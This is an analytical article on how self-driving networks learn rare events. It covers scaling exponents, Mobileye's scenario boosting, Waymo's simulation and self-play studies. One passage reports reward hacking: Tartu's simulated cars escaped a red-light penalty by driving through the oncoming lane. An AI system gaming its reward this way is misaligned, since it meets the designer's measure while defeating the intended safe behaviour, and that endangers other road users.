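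The error in the Mobileye derivation has no floor, because it counts only the cases the network could learn but hasn't. It should therefore be compared with the part of the language-model loss above the floor, which has an exponent of about 0.28. The derivation gives 0.25 at β = 2, which is quite close. This supports the derivation only mildly, because β can be chosen to fit almost any exponent below 0.5, but it does count against using 0.1.

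The choice matters enormously. Studies of driving models have fitted exponents of about 0.188 and 0.4 to the error in predicted paths:

| Exponent | Source | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 1,024 times | 10^20 times |
| 0.188 | Driving models | 40 times | 10^10.6 times (about 40 billion) |
| 0.28 | Chinchilla, for data | 12 times | 10^7.1 times (about 14 million) |
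| 0.4 | Driving models | 6 times | 10^5 times (100,000) |

The 8,192 hours of driving in NVIDIA's largest training set cover roughly 250,000 miles. At an exponent of 0.4, a hundredfold cut in error from that starting point would take about 25 billion miles, which Tesla's FSD customers drive in under two years. At 0.188, it would take about 3,600 years of all the driving in the United States. At 0.1, the required mileage is too large to be meaningful. The argument that scaling is impractically slow is therefore very strong at 0.1, strong at 0.188, and open to dispute at 0.4, at least for a company that could upload and train on all of its customers' driving.

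The table also treats loss as a failure rate. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua go from an exponent for loss to the observation that a safe car needs error rates far below one in 10,000. But if overtaking and staying behind are equally likely, a network that predicts those odds perfectly still has a loss of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) on that example, so a car could drive flawlessly and still have a high loss. The scaling laws don't show how many crashes a given cut in loss prevents.

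### How far the proof reaches

The proof covers a very simple network, with one layer of adjustable units between input and output, trained on one invented example at a time. In this data, 90% of examples are slight variations on a single common input, which has two equally likely labels. The other 10% are the rare inputs, each with one fixed label.

Real training averages over batches, but analyzing one example at a time makes little difference. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that a similar analysis holds for batches. A batch of 100 makes each step less noisy and reduces the number of steps, but by the same formula the total number of examples stays the same. The effect of using a single layer is harder to judge. They conjecture that deeper networks would do worse because errors would compound from layer to layer, but they don't prove it.

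I think the proof's weak point as a model of driving is its assumption that rare examples can have arbitrary labels.

In the proof, learning the right answer for one rare example doesn't help with the next, so the network has to learn each separately. On a road, a loose horse, a cow and a fallen ladder all call for roughly the same response, and a network that can handle cows may need only a few examples of horses. Pre-trained networks, which have already learned about animals and objects from other images, should help for the same reason. But the proof also makes rare examples easier to learn than real ones, because each looks identical every time, whereas horses appear at different distances, in different light and from different angles.

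The result also weakens as d grows. The network needs 1/(d × p) examples of the scenario, so a one-in-a-million scenario takes 1,000 examples when d is 1,000 and one when d is a million. Large networks have very high-dimensional inputs, but it isn't clear which of their many dimensions corresponds to d.

The noise in the model comes entirely from ambiguity, so the argument applies more strongly to some kinds of training than others. Whether a picture contains a pedestrian has one correct answer, so once a network gets the common pictures right, they stop changing its weights. The problem would affect Tesla's 2021 dataset, which trained networks to detect objects, much less than a dataset that trains a network to copy drivers' paths. In their companion post, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recommend adding detection and mapping tasks to end-to-end training for this reason.

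They also make two other criticisms of training a network to copy recorded paths. First, a path carries little information. A driver who notices a child on the pavement may follow exactly the same path as one who doesn't, so the recording teaches the network nothing about children. Second, networks learn shortcuts. A network can learn to stop or go based on the cars around it, without learning what a red light means, and it will appear to drive correctly until it reaches a junction with no other cars.

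The formula is an argument against training on each kind of scene only as often as it occurs on the road, but few companies train that way. Tesla uses triggers to raise the share of difficult scenes, so much of its practical disagreement with Mobileye is about who or what chooses the scenes.

### Training on the worst scenario

Averages hide rare failures in training as they do in tests, because ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Mobileye's answer begins there. An invented example with three scenarios shows the effect:

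| Scenario | Share of driving | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 99% | 0.1 |
| Merging | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| Fallen motorcyclist in the lane | 0.1% | 5 |

The average loss is about 0.109. Improving lane keeping by a tenth lowers it by 0.01, while eliminating the fallen-motorcyclist error lowers it by only 0.005, even though that error could kill someone. The small improvement in lane keeping therefore reduces the training loss twice as much.

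Boosting, a technique Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in the 1990s, addresses the scarcity of rare events in training data by giving more weight to the examples a model gets wrong and training again. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua see two problems with using it for driving. A single mislabelled recording would keep gaining weight, because the model can never get it right. Boosting also can only reweight what is in the training set, which may hold too few versions of a rare scenario to learn from.

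Their version, scenario boosting, minimises the worst average loss over scenarios:

minimise, over the network's weights, the maximum over scenarios s of the average loss on variations of s

In the invented example, this focuses training entirely on the fallen motorcyclist until its loss falls below 0.5, the loss for merging. Averaging within each scenario limits the effect of bad labels, since one mislabelled clip barely changes an average over many. The variations can come from recordings or from a generator, so training isn't limited to the original dataset.

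Taking the maximum ignores how often a scenario occurs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's rare scenarios include an aeroplane on the road. If a network handled that worse than it handled cyclists at night, a developer following the objective literally would put all the effort into the aeroplane, although many more cyclists would be at risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reply in effect that a failure which repeats whenever the conditions match is unacceptable, however rare the conditions are. They also accept that a long average time between failures is necessary. A developer would presumably have to balance the two goals, but they give no rule for doing so.

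Meteor is the in-house AI agent that Mobileye built to find the worst scenarios. It works on an index of millions of hours of driving. For every clip in the index, a model that handles both images and text has written a description of about 120 words, given scores for qualities such as visibility and rarity, and recorded categories such as weather and road type. Meteor can then search by meaning and filter the results, for example to night-time clips with a rarity score above 6. The cycle runs as follows:

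1. Meteor examines a failure of the current network and proposes a cause. In one example, the network seems to need a visible head, torso and legs before it recognises a pedestrian.
2. It writes searches that should find more cases with the same cause, such as "Torso visible, no legs" or "Feet hidden by car hood".
3. It runs the searches, ranks the clips and picks the most informative.
4. It tests the network on them. If the loss is clearly worse than average, the failure is reproducible and the hypothesis stands. If not, the original failure was probably a one-off, and Meteor drops it.
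5. It adds the clips to the training data, and the network trains on them.

When the index holds too few examples, a second tool called Genario generates artificial video of the scenario. Mobileye says Genario varies the light, weather, road layout and obstacle position, so one recorded failure can become many training examples. Meteor is designed to ignore "black swan" events, combinations of circumstances so unusual that they will probably never recur.

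The cycle depends on volume at the start because Meteor can only investigate a failure that appears in its data. Two million hours of driving at 30 miles per hour would cover 60 million miles, in which a loose horse that appears once per 10 million miles would turn up about six times. That might be enough to notice the problem and generate more examples. At the same speed, NVIDIA's 8,192 hours would have only about a one-in-40 chance of containing a single horse. The method doesn't require recordings of thousands of horses, but it does require the first few. Meteor also has to describe the scenario in words, so it may miss a failure that comes from a subtle combination of lighting and geometry with no obvious name.

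Mobileye's posts report no results. They don't give the network's error on a scenario before and after a round of Meteor, the number of scenarios fixed, or any change in crashes or driver takeovers. They also don't compare the method with simpler ones, such as adding more random driving or writing triggers by hand. So far, the only support for scenario boosting is the theory and examples of what the search finds.

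Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the theory, because an argument that end-to-end networks can't simply learn from more data helps it sell an alternative. Shalev-Shwartz is its chief technology officer (Fondation Hadamard biography), and Shashua was still its chief executive in late October 2026 (Globes, 2026, *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3*). The investor slides compare Mobileye's system, which combines several AI components around cameras, with Tesla's single end-to-end network and Waymo's reliance on lidar. Mobileye plans to open its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*).

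The view is much older than the robotaxi plan. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, described cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than a system divided into meaningful parts. They were at Mobileye then too, so the paper shows that they have held this position consistently, but it isn't independent support for it.

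### The curse of rarity

Henry Liu of the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University in Beijing reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), a commentary in *Nature Communications*. By "curse of rarity" they mean that safety-critical events are so rare, in a world with so many variables, that most data contains almost no information about them.

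Their theorem concerns the gradient, the list of adjustments to the weights that each training step estimates from a batch of data. They divide the data into normal events and rare critical ones, and compare the gradient estimated from all the data with the gradient estimated while ignoring the normal events. If the normal events contribute nothing on average, both estimates are correct on average. But the variance of the full estimate, which measures how much it varies from batch to batch, is at least 1/p times that of the other, where p is the probability of a critical event. If critical events make up one in a million samples, ignoring the normal data reduces the variance by a factor of at least a million.

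This agrees with Mobileye's formula. The data needed to pick out the signal grows with 1/p² when the estimate uses everything, but only with 1/p when it ignores the normal events. If the normal events are ignored, an event ten times rarer takes ten times as much driving, as in the volume arithmetic, instead of a hundred times as much. So the fleet-size calculation can be roughly right for a company that filters its recordings well and far too optimistic for one that trains on everything.

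The theorem needs two assumptions that fit best at different stages of training. The first is that normal events contribute nothing on average, which is true for a driving network only after it has learned ordinary driving. Liu and Feng's own example is a different task, training simulated cars to behave dangerously in order to test a self-driving system, where normal driving teaches nothing from the start. The second assumption is that individual adjustments are about as large for normal events as for critical ones. Liu and Feng say this holds best at the beginning of training, when the weights are still random. Later, the adjustments from normal events should shrink as the network masters them, and so should the advantage of ignoring them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's point about ambiguity partly resolves this problem, because it gives a reason for the adjustments to stay large even in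 a trained network. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold strictly in practice.

Liu and Feng disagree with Mobileye on one point. They consider the shape of the distribution irrelevant, since a rare event is hard to learn whether or not there is a long tail of other events. That is true for a single event, but the shape affects how fast the total error falls, because it determines how many other rare events are left.

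Liu and Feng also give a reason to doubt that changing the mix will be enough. In safety-critical perception tasks, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing data usually cope with ratios below a thousand. They suggest three approaches, which developers could combine:

- Train on more data about rare events, whether recorded or generated. They caution that defining a rare event is difficult and that there is little theory to guide the choice.
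- Build models that generalise and reason better. People learn to drive in under 100 hours, so it is possible in principle to handle rare events without thousands of examples of each.
- Make critical events less frequent, for example with formal rules that keep the car out of danger or with sensors built into the road.

The second approach challenges the cases for both volume and diversity. If a network could work out from general knowledge what to do about a loose horse, neither a billion more miles nor a carefully chosen set of horse clips would matter much.

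Liu's group has since worked on the first approach, and one way to get more data about rare events is to define them more broadly. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes a study that trained driving software on near misses as well as crashes. Near misses occur about a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated testing, and they show a car avoiding a crash. If a near miss were as informative as a crash, a thousandfold larger share would cut the data needed a millionfold under Mobileye's formula, but real near misses are surely less informative. The university reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at its test track, though its announcement does not give the crash rates behind the figure.

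Liu also describes a "seesaw problem" with any attempt to train on chosen failures. After engineers train the network on variations of one problem, another side of it appears, or an entirely new problem does. Scenario boosting should catch some of these failures, because a scenario that gets worse can become the new worst case, but only if Meteor has already named that scenario and has enough clips to test it.

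## The case for simulated and driverless experience

Tesla and Mobileye both start from recordings of people driving, though they disagree about which ones to train on. Waymo is the best-known advocate of a third position, that a car also needs experience of its own driving because recordings of people, however many or varied, leave out much of what it has to learn.

### What recordings of people leave out

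Recordings of careful drivers contain few of the situations that a driving model's own mistakes create. If a model makes ten decisions a second, and one in 10,000 puts the car somewhere a careful driver would not be, such as half across a lane line on a bend, this happens about every 17 minutes. Another million hours of careful driving would add few examples of how to recover. A model can get those examples by making mistakes and experiencing the consequences, but it can do so safely only in a simulator.

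Some events are also too rare for any fleet to have encountered. At 13.7 billion miles a year, Tesla's customers would encounter an event that happens once per 100 billion miles about once every seven years on average.

A recording also shows only what followed from the driver's choice. If the driver braked when another car cut in, the recording doesn't show whether swerving would have ended in a crash, but a simulator can run both braking and swerving.

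### Waymo's version of the argument

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, set out the company's view in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). Waymo agrees with much of the other two positions. It credits large models and vast datasets with gains like those of language models. Like Mobileye, it also looks for data where its collection is thin, according to Scale AI's summary of an earlier talk by Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov. But Waymo also relies on closed-loop simulation, an automated reviewer and an independent check inside the car.

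Traffic in Waymo's closed-loop simulator reacts to the tested car, unlike the replayed traffic in the Lyft test, so engineers can compare braking with swerving when a driver cuts across three lanes. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a score for what happens, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well.

Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic to look for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. The Critic does much the same job as Tesla's triggers, but it can't rely on driver takeovers to flag mistakes, because the cars have no drivers. Waymo does not report how many mistakes the Critic misses.

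A separate AI-based system inside the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that risks a collision. Training data therefore matters a little less, because the car may avoid a crash even in a situation its main network has never learned. Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety bar at the scale on which it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

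Waymo then trains on the driving that the Critic or riders have flagged, in a cycle much like Tesla's data engine. The biggest difference is that no person was responsible for the driving in Waymo's driverless cars.

### Supervised and driverless miles

Waymo's tenth lesson is that nothing can replace driverless miles. The company describes improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone as a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of a mountain until the climber reaches it and sees higher ground. Waymo doesn't name a competitor in the lesson, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* reads it as aimed at Tesla.

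Engineers probably learn more from a driverless mile than from a supervised one. When a supervising driver takes over, the recording shows a person's driving from then on, so engineers can't see whether the software would have braked in time. They can simulate what it would have done, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator. A driverless car also has to deal with whatever comes next, such as finding a way out after stopping in front of a fire engine.

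People also affect the record in smaller ways. If a driver presses the accelerator when the car hesitates at a four-way stop, the driver hides the hesitation from everyone else at the junction. Waymo says humans or simulations might "unconsciously smooth over" new situations. Customers also choose when to switch the software on, so the record may lack the miles they find most worrying.

The main argument for supervised customer driving is quantity. Tesla's customers drive as many supervised miles in about five days as Waymo's entire record of 200 million driverless miles. An event that happens once per 10 million miles would appear about 20 times in Waymo's record and about 1,400 times a year in Tesla's. When a driver takes over, the recording also shows how a person handled the software's likely mistake, whereas a driverless car's recording has the mistake but no human response to copy.

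Driverless miles are also selective. A company can responsibly remove the driver only where its system already works well, so driverless miles can't be what made the system good enough to drive without one. Waymo, for example, tests on closed courses before it removes the driver. The case for driverless experience is therefore most plausible for the last stage of development, when the remaining failures are ones nobody has seen.

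A car with an empty driver's seat may still get human help. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, by strangecosmos, quotes an interview in which Karpathy described elaborate centres of remote staff and said that people were more involved than viewers might expect. He added that he didn't know the full extent of their involvement.

Waymo reports no experiment that would settle the matter, such as training the same network on a million supervised miles and on a million driverless miles, then comparing the results. Axios points out that the standards Waymo proposes favour a company with a long head start, and that Waymo's experience doesn't end the debate. Electrek reports that Tesla's supporters reply that its software is close to working everywhere and will quickly overtake Waymo once it does, but sees no clear evidence of this yet.

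### How a world model generates driving

A world model is a network that predicts what a car's sensors would pick up next, given what has happened so far and what the car does. Waymo announced one in February 2026. As Waymo (2026) describes it in *The Waymo World Model*, a simulation runs roughly like this:

1. Engineers start from a recorded drive, a road layout or a written prompt.
2. The driving software receives camera images and lidar readings and chooses what to do.
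3. The world model generates the images and readings that the car would receive after doing it.
4. The software responds to those, and the cycle repeats.

In one example, the simulation follows a real recording of a vehicle coming the wrong way, then switches to generated images and lidar data as Waymo's car moves out of the vehicle's path.

Many earlier simulators rebuild a recorded scene in 3D. They look realistic near the recorded route but break down farther away, because no camera captured those areas. A world model fills in the missing parts with plausible content. Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model pretrained on a very large and varied set of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar readings. Because of that pretraining, it can depict things Waymo's cars have never encountered, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating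 furniture.

Engineers can also use simulation to vary a single rare clip. Waymo shows six times of day and five kinds of weather. Combining these with ten starting positions for a loose horse would turn one clip into 300 versions. These are less useful than 300 separate recordings, since they may all show the same horse moving in much the same way, but they stop a network from learning that horses appear only at dusk in the rain. Mobileye's Meteor uses generated clips for a similar purpose.

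The model can turn ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded. This may be its most useful feature for rare events, because it lets Waymo use footage from other drivers, who together drive far more than any one company's fleet. However, Waymo's announcement gives only examples, with no measurement of how much training in generated scenes improved its driving software.

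### Self-play

In self-play, simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves, without human recordings. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe a very large test of the idea at Apple, using a simulator called GIGAFLOW. Training works as follows:

1. The simulator places up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at random on one of eight synthetic maps, which it also stretches and flips, and gives each a destination.
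2. One network of about six million weights controls all of them. It receives the road layout and the positions and speeds of nearby road users, but no camera images and no information about where the others are going.
3. Each road user earns rewards for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane, and penalties for crashing, running red lights or stop signs, and accelerating harshly. The size of each reward varies between them, so some drive cautiously, others jump lights and a few drive against the traffic.
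4. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the network expected, and less likely if it turned out worse.

*TerraZero* (2026) describes self-play as an automatic curriculum. As the network improves, the traffic around it improves too, so the situations get harder without anyone designing them.

Most simulated driving is uneventful too, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discard up to 80% of the samples, removing those whose outcomes nearly matched the network's predictions. This puts into practice Liu and Feng's advice to ignore normal events, and it avoids their problem of having to define rare events in advance.

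A full self-play training run covers 1.6 billion simulated kilometres (about a billion miles), equivalent to 9,500 years of driving. It takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and costs less than $8,000, or under $5 per million kilometres. The average speed is only 19 km/h because the driving is slow, crowded city driving. Volume still matters in self-play, as many of the harder skills, such as merging several streams of traffic at a road closure, became reliable only after 90 million to 1.6 billion kilometres.

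The finished network beat the best specialised systems on three public driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On one, built from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that their car could have avoided only five. In many of the others, the car was already touching something when the scene began, or a simulated vehicle swerved into it.

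The best-known result in "Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play" is an average of 17.5 years of simulated driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once per 829,000 kilometres. But the same network drove every vehicle in the simulation, with settings that put safety first. The result shows that cautious copies of one driver can share a road with very few incidents, which is much easier than driving safely among people.

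*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt at the University of Tartu in Estonia to build a system like Apple's for eventual use on the city's streets. On the test routes of CARLA, a public driving simulator, the two Tartu networks scored 29 and 30 out of 100, against 93 for Apple's. They were a tenth of the size and trained on 57 and 630 years of driving instead of 9,500, so the gap doesn't refute Apple's result.

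One cause of the red-light violations was reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the car's own lane, so the network learned to go round it through the oncoming lane. This explained about 16% of the 110 violations that the researchers reviewed by hand.

The networks also failed to learn who should give way. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one case. Among copies of the same driver, any habit that avoids a crash is good enough. But a person on the main road expects to go first, and a car trained by self-play to go first from the side road could pull out in front of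 them.

*SPACeR* (2025) treats this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It rewards the simulated cars for driving like a reference model trained on human recordings. This brings back human data as a guide to how people behave, while the practice still comes from simulation.

The copies may not be essential either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with reinforcement learning for a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic. The self-play versions averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 across six closed-loop tests, about the same as the single car, despite training for twice as many updates. Most of the benefit may come simply from practising in a simulator.

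Two other studies bring self-play closer to use in real cars. GIGAFLOW gave its network the positions of other vehicles, but a real car has to work them out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) therefore trained from simulated camera images, using a method called DAgger, in which the learner drives and an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches. This is still imitation, but the examples now include situations that result from the learner's own mistakes. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving model to a new city through self-play on a map of that city, so a developer could prepare for the city without recording anyone driving there.

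### Tests of synthetic rare events

The evidence that generated clips help a network with rare events comes from a few small tests. In one, *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) looked at lorries carrying large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. The study, led from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, found fewer than five such clips in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. At that rate, collecting 500 real clips would take at least 20 million hours.

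The researchers adapted their video generator to the lorries by training it on an equal mix of tree-lorry clips and ordinary driving, then generated 500 ten-second clips. They trained one detection network on 50,000 real clips and another on the same clips plus the 500 synthetic ones. On a test set with 99 marked appearances of the lorries, the first network found 1.0% of them and the second found 69.7%. Accuracy on ordinary objects was nearly the same, at 66.7% for the first network and 66.8% for the second.

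This is a very large gain from enlarging the training set by 1%, and it fits Mobileye's argument that the share of a rare scenario in the data matters more than the total amount of data. But the test measured whether a network could find the lorry, which is easier than driving safely behind it. Because the logs contain so few real clips, the 99 appearances probably come from a handful of lorries, and it is unclear from the description of the test whether the generator had learned from some of the same lorries.

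Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, tested driving itself, using synthetic clips that each begin with a real front-camera video of a rare event. Software estimates the path the camera took and generates what cameras pointing in other directions would have recorded. The driving model trains on the real front view, an enlarged crop of it and two generated side views. The study therefore tests whether dashcam footage can stand in for recordings from a full set of cameras, but doesn't test invented events.

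The researchers started with Alpamayo-R1, an NVIDIA driving model, and trained copies of it further on different sets of clips. Each copy then drove through rare situations in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes in 3D:

| Further training | Driving score (higher is better) | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
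| Real rare clips from NVIDIA | 0.764 | 0% |
| Synthetic versions of the NVIDIA rare clips | 0.748 | 0% |
| Real rare clips from NVIDIA and Waymo | 0.736 | 5.6% |
| Synthetic versions of both | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The sets with rare clips seem to include the 10,000 random clips as well, since each pass through the training data covered about 12,250 samples. If so, the comparison changes both the amount of data and the mix.

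Random clips produced about four-fifths of the total improvement from 0.534 to 0.764. Some of that probably comes from the model adapting to the camera set-up. The remaining gain from rare clips is 0.048 with real clips and 0.032 with synthetic ones.

Those differences rest on very few runs. Liu and colleagues describe 53 events with two runs each, but the percentages and averages in their main table fit just 18 scored results per model: eight at complex intersections, six with uncommon vehicles, two with cyclists and two in work zones. The figures for the model with no further training fit 17. If that count is right, the random-clip model had two collisions and the models trained with NVIDIA's rare clips had none. If two collisions fell at random among 36 runs, 18 from each of two models, one model would have both about half the time.

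At complex intersections, training on synthetic clips produced a score of 0.747, compared with 0.659 for random clips. For cyclists and uncommon vehicles, synthetic clips led to slightly lower scores than random ones. The table is strong evidence that further training helped, but weak evidence that rare clips helped more than random ones. It can't show whether real clips are better than synthetic ones.

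Adding Waymo's rare clips to NVIDIA's real ones lowered the score from 0.764 to 0.736. Liu and colleagues suggest that Waymo's clips show the wrong kind of intersection. NVIDIA's set had 671 examples of cones or closures that override the painted lanes and 62 of people directing traffic, while Waymo's had 52 and none. This explanation is reasonable, but the category has only eight results, so one bad run could also account for most of the drop.

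### What generators and simulators can miss

A generator can depict only things it has learned or combinations of them. The Meituan researchers found that training on general driving data didn't give them reliable control over rare objects, so they needed the first few clips of the tree lorry. Waymo can generate a wider range of objects with Genie 3, since internet-scale video contains many more elephants than driving logs do. But a model that renders an elephant accurately may still simulate the wrong reaction when a car brakes hard beside it. Generators are most needed for rare scenes like this, which are also the hardest to verify because engineers have few real recordings to compare them with.

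A network can also learn features of its simulator that real roads don't share. Sisask and colleagues' networks made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers randomly varied how strongly each simulated car responded to steering and acceleration. About 84% of the red-light violations they reviewed arose because CARLA, unlike their own simulator, counts a violation when the light turns red after a car has passed the line but before it has fully entered the junction. These problems appeared between two simulators, and a real road adds worn tyres, glare and people who behave oddly. Varying the simulation helps only with differences that someone thinks to vary. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they can make no claim about real roads until somebody transfers such a network to a real car.

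A person also usually has to think of the scenario, as Karpathy objected in 2019. Waymo's engineers write the prompts for their world model, and the Meituan researchers chose the tree lorry because they already knew about it. Self-play avoids some of this, because nobody scripted the merges that GIGAFLOW's cars learned. But cars can't encounter a loose horse in a simulation that contains only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

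Waymo's answer is that driverless miles reveal what nobody thought to simulate, although a larger fleet would probably meet such events sooner.

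## How prediction error falls as driving hours grow

The arguments for volume, diversity and simulation all depend on how much a model learns from another hour of recorded driving. A company with a large fleet has a lasting advantage if the model's error keeps falling quickly, but if the fall slows to almost nothing, the company has to change what it records or how it trains. Several developers have measured this for imitation learning by training the same kind of network on increasingly large driving datasets and scoring it in open-loop tests.

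### A straight line or a curve that flattens

At Li Auto, Zheng and colleagues used training sets of 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations, the largest of which holds about 30,000 hours. Their network received images from seven cameras, lidar readings and two seconds of history, and predicted the car's path for the next six seconds. They trained each model until it stopped improving, so the largest set took about 50 times as many training steps as the smallest. On 1,300 test demonstrations, the average displacement error followed this formula:

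error = 0.6833 × X^(−0.188)

In the formula, X is the amount of data. The researchers normalised (rescaled) the error, so the formula gives relative changes, not errors in metres. To lower the error by 10%, a developer needs 0.9^(−1/0.188), or about 1.75, times the data. Starting from 30,000 hours, that means 22,500 more hours. Ten times the data lowers the error by 35%.

Naumann and colleagues at NVIDIA used ten training sets, doubling from 16 hours to 8,192, with each set containing all the smaller ones. They took training and test drives from separate areas, so a network couldn't do well by memorising streets. They also gave it no record of the car's earlier path, because that alone predicts much of what the car does next. Their smaller network, which used one front camera, had a final displacement error that fitted a curve with a floor:

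error = 0.543 + 1.358 × x^(−0.396)

Here x is in hours, and errors are relative to the error with 16 hours of training data, which is set to 1. At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.581, which corresponds to a measured error of 0.912 metres.

The Li Auto formula has no floor, but this is weak evidence that the error has none. A power law like this one is a straight line on a logarithmic plot. On such a plot, Zheng and colleagues' points have a correlation of −0.963, where −1 would be a perfect falling line, and they take this as strong support for a power law. But a flattening curve can do equally well. NVIDIA's formula has a floor, yet the values it gives for NVIDIA's ten training sets have a correlation of −0.97 on the same kind of plot. Li Auto's result therefore doesn't show whether the error would keep falling far beyond 30,000 hours.

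### What more hours would buy

The two formulas lead to very different plans for collecting data:

| Further fall in error | Extra hours, Li Auto formula (from 30,000) | Extra hours, NVIDIA formula (from 8,192) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,600 | about 4,000 |
| 3% | about 5,300 | about 29,000 |
| 5% | about 9,400 | about 273,000 |
| 10% | about 22,500 | impossible |

The last entry follows from the floor of 0.543, the error that would remain with unlimited data. Dividing 0.543 by 0.581 gives 0.934, so more driving could lower this network's error by at most another 6.6%. The comparison of exponents in the case for diversity left out this floor. The exponent of 0.4 applies only to the part of the error above the floor, so no amount of driving would cut the total a hundredfold.

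A big fleet could easily supply 273,000 hours of driving. At the average speed of NVIDIA's cars, that is about 8.5 million miles, which Tesla's customers together drive with FSD in under six hours. A company of that size can collect plenty of hours, but on NVIDIA's curve, adding more would reduce error only a little.

Extrapolations like these have a poor record, so Naumann and colleagues tested their own. They fitted formulas to the results from the sets of up to 2,048 hours, then used them to estimate how much data a developer would need to match the errors they had measured at 4,096 and 8,192 hours. The formula for all driving gave 2,593 and 4,793 hours, underestimating the data needed by about 40%. Its forecast of the error itself was only about 2% too low, but the curve is so flat that even a small mistake in the predicted error greatly changes the estimated hours.

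The estimated floor also changes as larger training sets are included in the fit. With the five smallest sets, up to 256 hours, the best fit has no floor. The floor is 0.79 metres when the 512-hour set is added, 0.81 with sets up to 2,048 hours, and about 0.85 with all ten sets. A developer who stopped at 256 hours would have expected the error to keep falling indefinitely. The figure of 273,000 hours may be too low because the estimated floor could rise again with more data. However, a single noisy result can shift the estimate a lot, and the researchers did not average over repeated training runs.

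### The choice of measure

*DriveGPT* (Huang, Wolff and colleagues, 2025), a study from the driverless-car company Cruise, fitted an even smaller exponent, 0.102. It used up to 120 million segments of human driving from the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Its networks took in a map and the positions of road users, but no camera images, and predicted the car's movement step by step, much as a language model predicts words.

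The researchers estimated that lowering their best loss by 10% would take another 350 million segments, and lowering it by 20% another 1.4 billion. Applying their formula directly to the 120 million segments gives smaller numbers, about 220 million and 950 million, probably because their best model already had a lower loss than the fitted line predicted.

The exponent of 0.102 is almost exactly the 0.1 that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use to argue that scaling is too slow, but like the early language-model figure, it comes from a formula with no floor. Including a floor raises the exponent for NVIDIA's curve from 0.08, with a straight-line fit, to 0.396.

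The Cruise results also show that other measures can improve much faster than loss. This table gives the results for one network of 26 million weights, relative to the smallest set. The loss column comes from the fitted formula and the others from measurements:

| Training segments | Loss | Average distance from the driver's path | Predicted paths that leave the road | Predicted paths that hit another road user |
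|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 21 million | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 85 million | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 120 million | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Training on about 55 times as much data cut the loss by a third, the distance by half and the predicted collisions by four-fifths. These are still open-loop results, and the distance is a lenient measure because it counts only the closest of the model's six predicted paths.

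Most of the gain came early. Increasing the data by 41%, from 85 million to 120 million segments, lowered the distance by only 1.4% but cut the share of paths leaving the road by 17%. Judged by distance alone, the extra data would have seemed to make almost no difference.

### Lane keeping, lane changes and turns

An average over all driving also hides differences between manoeuvres. Naumann and colleagues fitted each type separately for their smaller network. The table adds what their formulas imply for unlimited data:

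| Manoeuvre | Error at 8,192 hours | Fall since 16 hours | Further fall with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 0.880 m | 42% | about 6% |
| Lane changes | 1.543 m | 30% | about 6% |
| Turns | 1.731 m | 41% | about 3% |

Extra hours reduced prediction error most for lane keeping, which already had the smallest errors, and least for lane changes. Error on turns fell steadily but was starting to level off at the largest dataset size. These figures apply to an unchanged mix of manoeuvres, so they don't show what would happen if a developer added only lane changes.

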